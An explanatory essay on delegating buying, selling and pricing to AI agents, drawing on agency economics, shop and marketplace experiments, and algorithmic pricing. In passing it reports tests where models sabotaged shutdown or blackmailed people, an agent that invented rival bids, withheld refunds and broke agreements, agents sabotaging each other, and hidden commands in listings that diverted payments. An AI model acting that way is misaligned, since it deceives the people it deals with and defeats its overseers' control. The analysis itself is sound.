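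Suppose that the owner knows which plan is best for a branch 20% of the time, and that her agent knows 90% of the time, independently of her. When she knows, she imposes her own choice. When only the agent knows, she accepts its proposal, because its plans are on average better than doing nothing and picking one blindly could ruin her. The owner keeps the formal right to decide every case, but the agent's choice stands in 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of them. In another 8%, neither knows which plan is best, and the branch carries on as before.

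*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* lists overload and urgency among the factors that increase a subordinate's real authority. Both apply to the manager who receives 4,000 price proposals a day. If that manager knows better than the agent in only 1% of cases, the agent's choice stands in 89% of cases.

With a human subordinate, the owner can make the problem worse by learning more herself, even though that is the obvious remedy. Suppose she studies until she knows the best plan half the time. Her subordinate now has less reason to work out the best plan, since she is more likely to overrule him. If his chance of knowing it falls in proportion to the chance that his knowledge will affect the decision, it drops from 90% to 56%, and the chance that at least one of them knows falls from 92% to 78%. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call it a paradox that a boss can sometimes get more out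 of her staff by staying ignorant.

Overruling a program doesn't reduce its effort, so the owner of an agent can usually learn as much as she likes without making its work worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add a more speculative worry that a very capable system pursuing its own goal strategically might withhold the information a person would need to stop it.

They also suggest that an agent's requests for guidance could reveal something about its aims, because a badly aligned agent loses more by being overruled than a well-aligned one does. Counting the requests wouldn't work, since an agent could ask about harmless matters and keep quiet about the rest. A manager using this idea would need to look at which decisions the agent brings to her, and especially at the ones it doesn't.

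### When a better AI makes people work less

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to a firm that has both an employee and an AI. The firm must pick one of several projects without knowing what they are worth. One is best for the firm, another is best for the employee, and choosing without information is worse than choosing no project. The AI finds the firm's best project with probability *E*, without effort. The employee has to work to find out what the projects are worth, and succeeds with probability *e*. He then prefers his own favourite, which gives the firm only a fraction *α* of what its best project would. The firm gives the final say to either the employee or the AI, and the other reports what they know.

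If the AI has the final say, the employee's work matters only when the AI finds nothing. His work matters more often when he has the final say, because it saves him from having to accept a project he likes less. He therefore works at least as hard when he is in charge, and usually harder. Under either arrangement, he works less as the AI improves, which Athey and colleagues describe as a temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

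With the AI in charge, the firm expects *E* + (1 − *E*)*eα*, counting its best project as 1. In the simplest case that Athey and colleagues consider, the employee's effort works out at *e* = 1 − *E*. Here is what happens if *α* is 0.9 (a figure chosen for illustration):

| Chance that the AI knows | Chance that the employee knows | Value to the firm | Value if he worked as hard as with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
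| 0% | 100% | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.741 | 0.930 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.725 | 0.950 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.836 | 0.980 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.952 | 0.995 |

This firm is worse off with an AI that succeeds half the time than with no AI. Raising the AI's success rate harms the firm until the rate reaches about 44%, and the AI is worth having only once the rate reaches about 89%. A firm might therefore prefer a less accurate system than the best one it could get.

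These figures are deliberately stark, because the formula assumes that an employee without an AI always finds the answer. Athey and colleagues prove that a better AI always benefits the firm if it barely changes the employee's effort, or if his aims differ so much from the firm's that his effort is worth little.

Giving the employee the final say can help the firm if he has enough to lose from the AI's choice. Suppose he works with the AI that succeeds half the time. If the firm's best project is worth 90% as much to him as his own favourite, he is happy to let the AI choose, and the firm gets 0.72, no better than before. If it is worth only 20% as much to him, he works hard to avoid it, and the firm gets 0.86. Athey and colleagues extend this idea to what they call an antagonistic AI, where the firm deliberately lets the system recommend projects the employee will hate so that he does the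 work himself.

Firms seem unlikely to choose a worse AI on purpose to keep an employee attentive. The model focuses on who decides and leaves out bonuses, and paying the employee for the errors he catches seems a better way to hold his attention. A worse AI also does damage whenever he fails to step in. Still, it does seem right that a firm can't predict how well a person and an AI will do together from the AI's accuracy alone. Athey told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations need new ways to motivate people once AI does parts of their jobs. The model can't establish how much human reviewers actually slacken, which is an empirical question.

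The main version of the model also assumes that the AI always picks the best option for the firm if it finds it, while the employee has his own agenda. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield worry about nearly the opposite problem, an AI that works towards a badly written goal. A real owner may have both problems at once, with such an AI and a manager who would rather not check it.

Another way to share authority is to let one party correct the other. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Zhong in which each party in a chain may fix an existing mistake or introduce a new one. The party with the highest ratio of mistakes fixed to mistakes introduced should decide last. Suppose that 20% of draft orders are wrong. A checking program fixes 60% of wrong orders but spoils 10% of right ones, while a manager fixes only 30% but spoils only 2%. The manager's ratio is 15 and the program's is 6. If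 the program goes first and the manager second, 12.9% of orders end up wrong, compared with 14.7% in the reverse order. So a person who catches half as many errors as a machine may still be the better choice to decide last, if she rarely spoils good decisions. Hadfield and Koh think the final decision-makers are likely to be people for now, but they don't consider this inevitable.

### How far an agent resembles an employee

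Kolt accepts that AI agents raise the old problems of hidden information, authority and loyalty, but argues that the old solutions don't suit these agents well. Bonuses and fines work on people who care about money, and an AI agent doesn't by default. A developer could make it care, but Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that a program with its own resources to protect would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for somebody else. Kolt adds that software often fails through lack of competence, which a bonus can't fix, as when an agent meets a kind of customer it can't understand.

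AI agents do respond to incentives, and their training consists of little else. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that once a system's stated reward differs from what people want, the two sides are in a strategic conflict, even if the system has no selfish wishes in the ordinary sense. Hadfield and Koh cite tests from 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, and in which Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people who seemed to be trying to shut it down. These were tests, not business dealings, but the results are hard to reconcile with the view that an AI agent is a tool with no stake in anything. Agents differ from employees mainly in when their incentives are set. Developers set most of an agent's incentives before the shop owner ever sees it, and she can't change them much with a bonus.

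Kolt expects monitoring to become harder, since agents work too fast and at too large a scale for people to follow, and any AI that watches them may share their faults. Hadfield and Koh suggest that designing out laziness could make monitoring unnecessary. The two claims are compatible because they concern different kinds of monitoring. An owner needn't check whether her agent is working, but she has more reason than before to check whether it has correctly interpreted what she wants, particularly if she has copied it to 20 branches that will all repeat the same mistake.

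Holding an agent to a contract is harder still. The owner can dismiss it by withdrawing its authority, although Kolt warns that this gets expensive once the business depends on it. Because an agent has no money of its own, any contract in practice binds the people and firms behind it. Reputation is also a weak constraint on agents. A manager who cheats one employer may struggle to find another because he has a name and a record. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents lack an equivalent system of identity and registration, and that without reliable records they might be able to erase or falsify their history.

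Agents can also delegate work to others. Under common law, a human agent may normally appoint a subagent only if he reasonably believes the principal consents, or if he can't reach her in an emergency. A software agent can start copies of itself or hire a person online in the middle of a task. Kolt asks whether these helpers should report to the agent that appointed them or to the human principal, who may know far less about what the helpers are doing.

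All of this assumes that the owner is the principal. The law imposes a duty of loyalty on human agents, which Riedl and Desai summarise as a duty to act only for the principal's benefit within the relationship. An agent may not secretly profit from the principal's transactions, help the other side or use the principal's confidential information for personal gain. Kolt observes that AI agents don't show this "single-minded loyalty" by default, at least towards their users, and that this is no surprise when private companies build the most advanced ones for profit. The developer trains the model and can also add its own instructions to the user's. Hadfield and Koh note that these added instructions, known as system prompts, are generally hidden from users.

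Suppose the developer of the retailer's buying agent earns a commission from a supplier that charges £20.30 per kettle, while another supplier charges £20. If the agent buys 10,000 kettles from the first supplier, the owner loses £3,000, and nothing looks wrong because the price is below her limit of £21 per kettle. Holmström's cap doesn't prevent this, because it limits how much the agent spends but not which seller it chooses. The developer could also change the agent's bias overnight with a new system prompt.

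Kolt offers little evidence of how often developers steer agents in this way, and his argument rests mainly on their motives. A developer that wants to keep its customers has reasons to behave well, but only if customers can notice when it doesn't. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that agents widen the gaps in knowledge between the company that provides the model, the company that builds a product on it and the business that uses the product, which here is the retailer.

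Kolt discusses remedies including a duty to disclose conflicts of interest and a presumption of disloyalty, under which an agent would have to justify how its actions served the user. The presumption depends on the agent's justification being accurate, and Kolt says that scientists can't yet establish whether agents accurately report what they know. The retailer might learn more by giving the same order to agents from two developers and comparing the invoices, which is far easier than testing two human buyers this way. The comparison would still miss a commission that both developers were taking.

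## Giving instructions to agents that bargain, buy and run a business

After choosing an agent and limiting its spending, the owner still has to tell it what she wants. With a human buyer, she could leave a lot unsaid and correct him over the following weeks. An agent may finish the job in minutes, so her instructions may be her last input before the money is spent.

In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had AI agents trade on behalf of 69 of its employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what bargaining style. Their answers became the instructions for 69 Claude agents, which then traded with each other for a week while nobody could intervene. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees handed over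 the real goods. One employee received a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. His agent had apparently judged his taste very well but failed to recognise that he didn't need a second snowboard.

### What an instruction leaves out

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent, "Buy me new shoes." This instruction is another incomplete contract. It leaves out the size, price and delivery date, which the user also cares about, and an agent that takes it literally may ignore all three.

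Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, distinguish two reasons an agent may fail to do what its principal wants. She may be unable to put her preferences into words, or the agent may misread her words. Better models should reduce the misreading, but she may still have preferences she can't express. (An agent could help a little, for instance by pointing out that a house-hunter keeps returning to homes with large windows.) Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect people to adopt agents most readily where preferences are simple. For example, a home seller mostly trades price against speed, while a buyer cares about many things at once.

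Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Annie Liang that gives an extreme version of this. Each person has a software "clone" that searches an unlimited population for a good match but represents its owner slightly inaccurately. If a match depends on enough characteristics, people do better by meeting just two candidates themselves. Real agents can ask their owners questions, which should help, but only if the owners know the answers.

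Some agents have received very little instruction. In April 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, put an agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, in charge of a Stockholm café. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona was told to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself. Within about a month it had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. According to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, the café was still unprofitable in November. It made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of those days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

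A more detailed instruction might have prevented the glove order, but it probably wouldn't have saved the café. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the strange orders on the agent's limited memory, which made it forget what it had already bought. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna, the Claude-based agent that manages Andon's shop in San Francisco, also forgot a policy it had written itself. A rule given at the start of a long job isn't much use if the agent has forgotten it by the time it applies.

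An agent's training can also pull it away from a goal it still remembers. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Its instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, were to "generate profits" by stocking popular products. Employees nevertheless talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) suggests that many such problems arose because the models were trained to be helpful, and that they ran the business like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

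For the second round, Anthropic used newer models and changed the instructions. The shopkeeper now had to research the price and delivery time of a new product before quoting either, and it could always see what it had paid for its stock. Prices went up, delivery estimates got longer, and weeks with losses largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the required procedures among the changes that helped most. That seems plausible, but Anthropic also changed the model and the tools in the same period, so nobody can say how much the procedures contributed.

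Adding a second agent as a manager, with sales targets and orders to avoid losses, was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It approved the shopkeeper's requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents used the same underlying model, so the manager shared most of the shopkeeper's weaknesses.

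### Goals that invite harmful means

A broad goal can also give the person who sets it an excuse. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis and colleagues (2025) paid people more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine by writing explicit rules (if the die shows 3, report 3), choosing a set of example reports for it to learn from, or setting a dial between accuracy and profit.

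About three-quarters of people stayed honest when they gave the machine explicit rules, but only 12–16% did when they used a dial. Choosing examples also led to more cheating than writing rules. Somebody who writes "if the die shows 3, report 6" has to spell out the lie, while somebody who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lie to the machine and avoid thinking about it. People also wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human or a language model to carry out. The models were far more likely than the humans to obey a fully dishonest request. Prohibitions written for the specific task reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

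In the die game, the only way to earn more is to lie, which isn't true of most businesses. A shop owner who asks her agent for more profit may expect better buying or a nicer window display, so the experiment can't show how many business owners want their agents to cheat. It does show that people ask for more dishonesty when they don't have to state it explicitly. Even an owner who never wanted any dishonesty still has to worry about what her agent will do with a broad goal.

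Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation by Andon Labs in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a year, setting prices, negotiating with suppliers and managing stock. The agent is scored only on its final bank balance. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 set a record of about $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in the tests it also invented rival bids when bargaining with suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* adds that it broke 11 agreements with competing agents.

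TechRepublic says the record came from a competition between agents, but TechFeed says it was the average of five runs in which Opus 5 had no competitors. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 came second in the competition, with about $7,000 against $7,400 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If that's right, breaking the agreements didn't win it first place. The models also knew they were in a simulation, so the results are weak evidence of how they would treat real customers.

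Two generations of Claude made opposite mistakes when given a profit goal. The one that ran an office shop gave away its stock, and the one that ran a simulated shop withheld refunds. An owner can't predict from the instruction "make a profit" which mistake an agent will make.

### Bargaining with somebody else's agent

Another weakness of instructions to a bargaining agent is that the owner writes them before she knows what the other side will do. Owners usually address this by setting a walk-away point, the worst price they would accept rather than go without a deal. Hadfield and Koh cite the economist Thomas Schelling's insight that people can gain by sending a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than they are. A designer can make an AI agent as stubborn as its owner likes.

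Suppose the retailer is selling a van. In this invented example, she would accept £4,000 and the buyer would pay up to £6,000, but neither knows the other's limit. If their agents split the difference between the two limits, the price is £5,000. If she tells her agent that her limit is £5,000, the price rises to £5,500 and she gains £500. But the buyer may also misstate his limit and tell his agent to stop at £4,800. The agents then find no price that both can accept, and the retailer and the buyer each lose the £1,000 they would have gained if both had given their true limits. Hadfield and Koh warn of this kind of race to the bottom.

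Anthropic's staff market offers some evidence on how to instruct a bargaining agent. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but they had also stated asking prices about $26 higher. After controlling for asking price, Anthropic found that the aggressive style made no significant difference. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less either. Stating a high price therefore seems to work better than telling the agent to be tough, although the asking prices weren't assigned at random, and people who ask for more may own better things.

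Anthropic acknowledges that its result is somewhat in tension with a 2025 study by Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra, which found that an agent's performance in negotiation depends on the demographic characteristics of the person it represents and on how that person writes the prompt. People who use the same software can therefore get different deals. The two results may be compatible. Claude interviewed all of Anthropic's participants and turned their answers into instructions, which probably evened out differences in how well they write prompts. The participants also all worked for one AI company. The study by Imas and colleagues is likely the better guide for an owner who writes her own prompt, while Anthropic's result suggests that a good interview could reduce her disadvantage.

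Some surprises come from parties the owner didn't know about. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a model each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others. The agents took one another's interference for sabotage and began locking each other out and killing each other's work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were settled by force or not at all. No owner could have listed this clash in advance, but she could tell her agent to stop and check with her if somebody keeps undoing its work.

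### What cheap agents do to a market

Shahidi and colleagues make the optimistic case for this delegation. Using a market takes effort, because someone has to find prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that the other side keeps them. In 1937 Ronald Coase used these transaction costs to explain why firms do some things themselves instead of buying them. If agents can do the same work for almost nothing, firms may buy more of what they now make, and people can skip the estate agent or the recruiter. People may also make deals that were never worth the trouble before. For example, one of Anthropic's agents sold 19 ping-pong balls for about the price of a coffee, a sale too small for most people to spend an afternoon arranging. Afterwards, 46% of the participants said they would pay for such a service.

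Shahidi and colleagues point out that people will also accept a slightly worse choice if it saves them enough effort, so the argument holds even if agents don't shop better than people. But the choice can't be much worse, and agents have to find what suits their owners, not just what is cheap.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested this at Microsoft in a simulated market where agents represented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want particular dishes and outdoor seating. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the dishes, and any other order was worth nothing. If the dishes cost $15 on average, a suitable meal at $14 left the customer $16 better off, while a $12 meal without outdoor seating left her $12 worse off.

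When agents received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. When they had to search for themselves, the leading models still did better than a shopper who buys the right dishes at the lowest price without checking the seating. This supports Shahidi and colleagues, because asking 20 restaurants about their seating is the sort of work people skip.

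But the agents chose worse when they had more options. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. They also took the first offer they received 60–100% of the time and rarely took the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, so a restaurant in that market would gain more from replying faster than from improving its food.

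Manipulation was a problem mainly for weaker models. Some businesses put false awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals or hidden commands into their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, but hidden commands often diverted every payment from GPT-4o and two smaller open models. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones seem harder to fool. In Anthropic's tests with four informants, one of whom sometimes lied, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. However, determined people can be more inventive than the tactics used in simulations. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes how Wall Street Journal reporters talked a version of the vending agent into giving away its entire stock.

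*Congestion* is harder to fix with a better model. Shahidi and colleagues note that job applications have become easy to send, and many employers already report receiving several times as many as in earlier years. The same could happen to suppliers. Asking 50 of them for a quote would cost the retailer's agent pennies, but if each spends ten minutes on a reply, her request uses more than eight hours of their time, and she will buy from only one. Suppliers could save that time by having agents reply, but there would be no more kettles to sell. When Anthropic's agents competed for places in a queue with limited capacity, one run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

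*Unequal agents* may be the least visible problem. In two secret versions of the staff market, Anthropic randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

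The participants hardly noticed the difference between the models. They rated both models' deals as equally fair, and 11 of the 28 people who had each model once preferred the deals Haiku got them. Perhaps a few dollars on second-hand goods didn't matter to them. But on larger purchases, an owner with a poor agent might lose money for years without realising it.

Agents do lower transaction costs, which will probably create some new markets. The tests provide weaker evidence that each buyer will be better off, particularly if sellers learn to exploit the agents' habits or everybody's agent joins the same queue.

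### One agent each, or one for everybody?

Colleagues who share a budget or a calendar have no prices to determine who gets what. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared two arrangements across 77 simulated scenarios. Either one agent served all the users, or each user had their own agent and the agents could message each other. The scenarios included a computing budget shared by researchers, a queue for software changes before a release, a fully booked clinic with urgent patients, and group bookings or food orders.

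Separate agents gave worse results for the group in all four settings. The table shows three of the settings, with scores as a percentage of the best possible result.

| Setting | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software release | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

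Paliskara and colleagues measured how often the final food order or booking met one user's special request. A single agent did this about twice as often as a group.

The reasons differed. In the computing test, many agents never acted, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as groups grew from four to 16. Some of OpenAI's and Alibaba's models instead often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking. In the group orders, somebody had nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but about half the time that agent ordered before the message reached its working memory. Messaging could even lower success rates. In clinic runs that could be compared with and without messaging, Opus 5 agents succeeded 69.5% of the time with it and 81% without it.

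These scores are for the group, and a user whose own agent pushes hard may still do better individually. A single agent shared by people who want different things also can't act solely for any one of them. That hardly matters for colleagues in one firm, but the retailer would be unwise to share a buying agent with her rival, even if it coordinated their orders well.

### What a principal can do

For an order of kettles, the retailer might write: "Buy up to 10,000, at no more than £21 each. Delivery by October matters more than saving the last 20p. Get three quotes before you choose, never claim an offer we don't have, and ask me before you sign." The evidence for some of these instructions is much stronger than for others.

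The strongest evidence is for stating priorities. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients the same day instead of suggesting alternatives, to act on information from relatives, and to finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate with Opus 5 rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the 84.3% that a single agent achieved with its original instructions. In the software queue, agents that knew the release manager's order of priority did as well as the single agent. But the researchers wrote these instructions after studying where the agents went wrong, so an owner who writes instructions without that knowledge should expect a smaller improvement.

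Good theory supports giving agents walk-away points, but the only evidence comes from asking prices in Anthropic's market. A ban on inventing offers should help if it is similar to the prohibitions that Köbis and colleagues tested, which reduced cheating but did not end it.

The value of testing an agent before use is harder to assess, because none of these experiments compared owners who tested with owners who didn't. Testing still seems worthwhile because owners' satisfaction is a poor guide to how well their agent performs. Participants in the staff market couldn't tell that they had the weaker model, but anyone who gave both models the same bike to sell would have seen a $27 difference in price. Tests also need to include customers who try to trick the agent, because the office shopkeeper became fairly good at honest business long before it could cope with colleagues who did this.

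Anthropic never gave its AI shopkeeper the means to pay, so a person had to confirm every purchase. Staff also stopped a contract to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids, and an offer to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the AI manager Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that people reviewed and carried out the decision. These cases show that people can catch serious mistakes, but they don't show how many mistakes go unnoticed.

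In the nearest thing to a controlled test, which involved no person, Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group orders and blocked the agent from checking out until it had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns respected the special request, compared with 46% of reruns without the block. A pause before an irreversible step can evidently help even when software enforces it, which leaves the owner fewer steps to approve. She will need the time this saves, because reviewing an agent's work is slow. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate that even non-technical employees there would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

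## Pricing software: commitment, collusion and the right to override

The right to override an agent can cost an owner money, even if she plans to use it only when the agent makes a mistake, because a rival who knows about it will plan around it. Being unable to give way can be an advantage, as it is for Schelling's stubborn negotiator. In the 1980s John Vickers, and separately Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, worked out what this means for an owner who delegates.

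### An agent that cares too much about sales

Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of £10 a unit. Each chooses its output without seeing the other's choice, and the price in pounds is 100 minus their total output. An owner who expects her rival to make *q* units earns most by making (90 − *q*)/2. If both owners reason this way, each makes 30 units and earns £900.

Now suppose one owner hands the decision to an agent and tells it to treat every unit sold as worth £22.50 more than the profit it brings. The agent makes 45 units. Her rival knows about the instruction, expects the high output and makes only 22.5. The owner earns £1,012.50. Her agent knows nothing that she doesn't, and she gains because her rival produces less in response to the instruction.

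| Who uses a sales-minded agent | Output | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 30 each | £40 | £900 each |
| One firm | 45 and 22.5 | £32.50 | £1,012.50 and £506.25 |
| Both firms | 36 each | £28 | £648 each |

When both owners delegate, each does best with a smaller bonus of £18 a unit. Both then earn less than if neither had delegated, while customers benefit. Neither owner gains by stopping alone, because an owner who went back to plain profit-seeking would earn only £576.

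A firm that is the only one to delegate loses its advantage if its owner can always override the agent. Once the rival has settled on 22.5 units, the owner would earn most, £1,139, by making 33.75 units, so she will want to overrule her agent and cut its output. A rival who knows that she can do this has no reason to keep its own output low, and when each firm allows for the other's reasoning, both return to 30 units and £900. If the owner can step in only half the time, and the rival never knows when, she keeps part of the gain, averaging about £950 while the rival makes about 25.7 units.

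Secret instructions fail for the same reason. A rival who can't see what the owner told her agent will assume she privately told it whatever suits her best, and the result is again 30 units each. In practice a rival may work out the instructions from months of behaviour, so secrecy weakens the effect but may not remove it. Software might also make instructions easier to prove. Hadfield and Koh point out that agents may be able to read each other's source code, and cite work by Moshe Tennenholtz in which programs that can do so cooperate even if they interact only once.

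An override can still be worth having, since a manager who catches a misplaced decimal point may save far more than £112.50. An owner who wants the benefits of both commitment and oversight could keep the right to step in when something goes wrong, for instance when a price falls below cost, and publicly give up the right to override ordinary decisions.

### Why price-setters delegate towards higher prices

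Shops usually choose prices rather than quantities, which reverses the advice to the owner. A firm that expects its rival to produce more will produce less, but a shop that expects its rival to charge more can raise its own price. Fershtman and Judd found that owners who compete on price therefore want managers who care less about sales than the owners do.

Two imaginary shops each pay £10 for a heater. Each sells 100 heaters, minus two for every pound of its own price, plus one for every pound of its rival's. If they compete, each charges £40 and earns £1,800. If one owner can commit to £42, her rival's best price is £40.50. She then earns £1,808 and the rival earns £1,860.50. Both gain at their customers' expense, and the shop that made no commitment gains more.

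Pricing software can do better than a fixed price because it can also react. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, model a firm whose program responds to a rival's price before the rival can change it again. The firm can rewrite the program only occasionally. The rival considers only its current profit, whereas ordinary theories of collusion require every firm to care about the future.

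Suppose the faster heater shop's program instantly matches any price the rival sets. The rival knows that both shops will charge whatever price it sets, so it picks the one that earns it the most when both charge it. That price is £55, the same price a cartel would choose, and each shop earns £2,025. The shops reach it without any agreement, because it is the rival's most profitable choice that day.

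The faster shop can take more than half of the gains with a different program, one that charges £54 as long as the rival charges £58 and otherwise responds at once with whatever price earns the faster shop most. The rival earns £1,824 if it charges £58 and at most about £1,808 if it charges anything else. When the rival charges £58, the faster shop earns £2,200. Customers are then worse off than they would be with a cartel, and Brown and MacKay show that this can happen more generally.

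But the owner has to leave the program alone. With the rival at £58, she could drop to £44.50 and earn £2,380 until the rival responded. If the rival expects her to do that, it won't charge £58. Brown and MacKay say that commitment lets the firm "tie its hands", and they quote a guide that praises one automated pricing tool because it "eliminates any rash pricing decisions". Customers might have benefited from those rash decisions. But prices in the model still rise when commitment is imperfect, so an occasional review of the software won't necessarily bring them down.

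Having a person approve every price at the other shop doesn't protect customers either, because approval takes time and makes that shop slower to change its prices. Its prices can rise even if its manager doesn't know that she is competing with a program. Suppose she just tries different prices and watches her profits. In a letter to the UK's competition authority, MacKay and Brown give the example of a rule that cuts a price by one cent for every three cents a rival cuts. Against such a rule, a £3 cut on heaters wins the manager five extra sales, instead of the six she would win if the other shop's price stayed the same. She therefore underestimates how much customers care about price, and charges more.

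Some data fit this account. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) studied online retailers that changed their prices at different speeds. They found that the retailer that repriced daily charged 10% more than the fastest retailer for the same products, and those that repriced weekly charged about 30% more. Slow retailers may differ in other ways, such as having more loyal customers, so speed may not explain the whole gap. Brown and MacKay also cite Byrne and colleagues, who found that unequal pricing speeds raise prices when they studied a petrol retailer that lost its quick view of rivals' prices under a legal settlement.

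### How two programs learn to keep prices high

A person wrote the rule in the heater example, but in algorithmic collusion the algorithms themselves learn to keep prices at a collusive level, with no agreement between people. The best-known demonstration, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), used a simple method called Q-learning.

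A Q-learning program keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. In this experiment, each of two sellers could charge one of 15 prices, and a situation was the pair of prices they had charged in the previous round. The table therefore had 3,375 cells, one for each of the 15 prices in each of the 225 situations. Each cell held an estimate of the total profit that would follow from charging that price in that situation, with later profits counting slightly less.

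After each round, the program updates the cell it has just used:

new value = (1 − *α*) × old value + *α* × (profit this round + *δ* × best value in the new situation)

Here *α* is the speed of learning, 0.15 in the main experiment, and *δ* is the weight on the future, 0.95. Suppose a cell holds 5.00, the round earns 0.30, and the best cell in the new situation holds 5.20. The target is 0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20 = 5.24, so the cell's value rises to about 5.04.

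At first the program picks prices at random to find out what they earn. Over time it experiments less and picks the price with the highest value in its table more often. With the main settings, it still chooses at random about 67% of the time after 100,000 rounds, but only 2% after a million. It is given no information about demand and can't communicate with the other seller.

Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0% is the profit from ordinary competition and 100% is what a perfect cartel would earn. Two pricing programs reached 85%, three reached 64%, and four reached 56%.

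The threat of punishment could stop one program from undercutting the other, as the kettle retailer's figures show. Both shops earn £1,000 a week at £30, and a shop that cuts to £27 alone earns £1,120. Suppose the other shop then matches the cut for a week before both return to £30. The shop that cut first earns £1,120 and then £770, a total of £1,890 over two weeks, compared with £2,000 if it had stayed at £30. If it cares about next week's earnings, it will therefore keep its price at £30.

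To see whether their programs had learned something similar, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled and then forced one program to undercut the other for one round. The other program cut its price in response, and both usually returned to their earlier prices within five to seven rounds. From a starting price of 1.78, the second program dropped to about 1.54 however large the first cut had been. Competition would give a price of about 1.47 and a monopoly about 1.92. Undercutting reduced the program's profit in more than 95% of cases.

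Two further checks support this explanation. Programs with no memory of past prices, which can't punish anyone, priced almost competitively. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the weight on future profits to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%.

### Punishment or habit?

A newer experiment casts doubt on whether the programs' price cuts are punishment. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in nearly the same market and reproduced the high prices and the response to a forced price cut. They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the other program cut its price just as it had after an undercut, though a cartel member would have little reason to punish a partner for charging more.

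They attribute this to how the programs move between situations. In 914 of the pairs, all 225 situations eventually lead back to the same high price or the same cycle of prices. Prices would therefore recover from any disturbance, even one that gave neither program a reason to punish the other. Calvano and colleagues saw nearly the same thing in 92% of their sessions but took it as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation.

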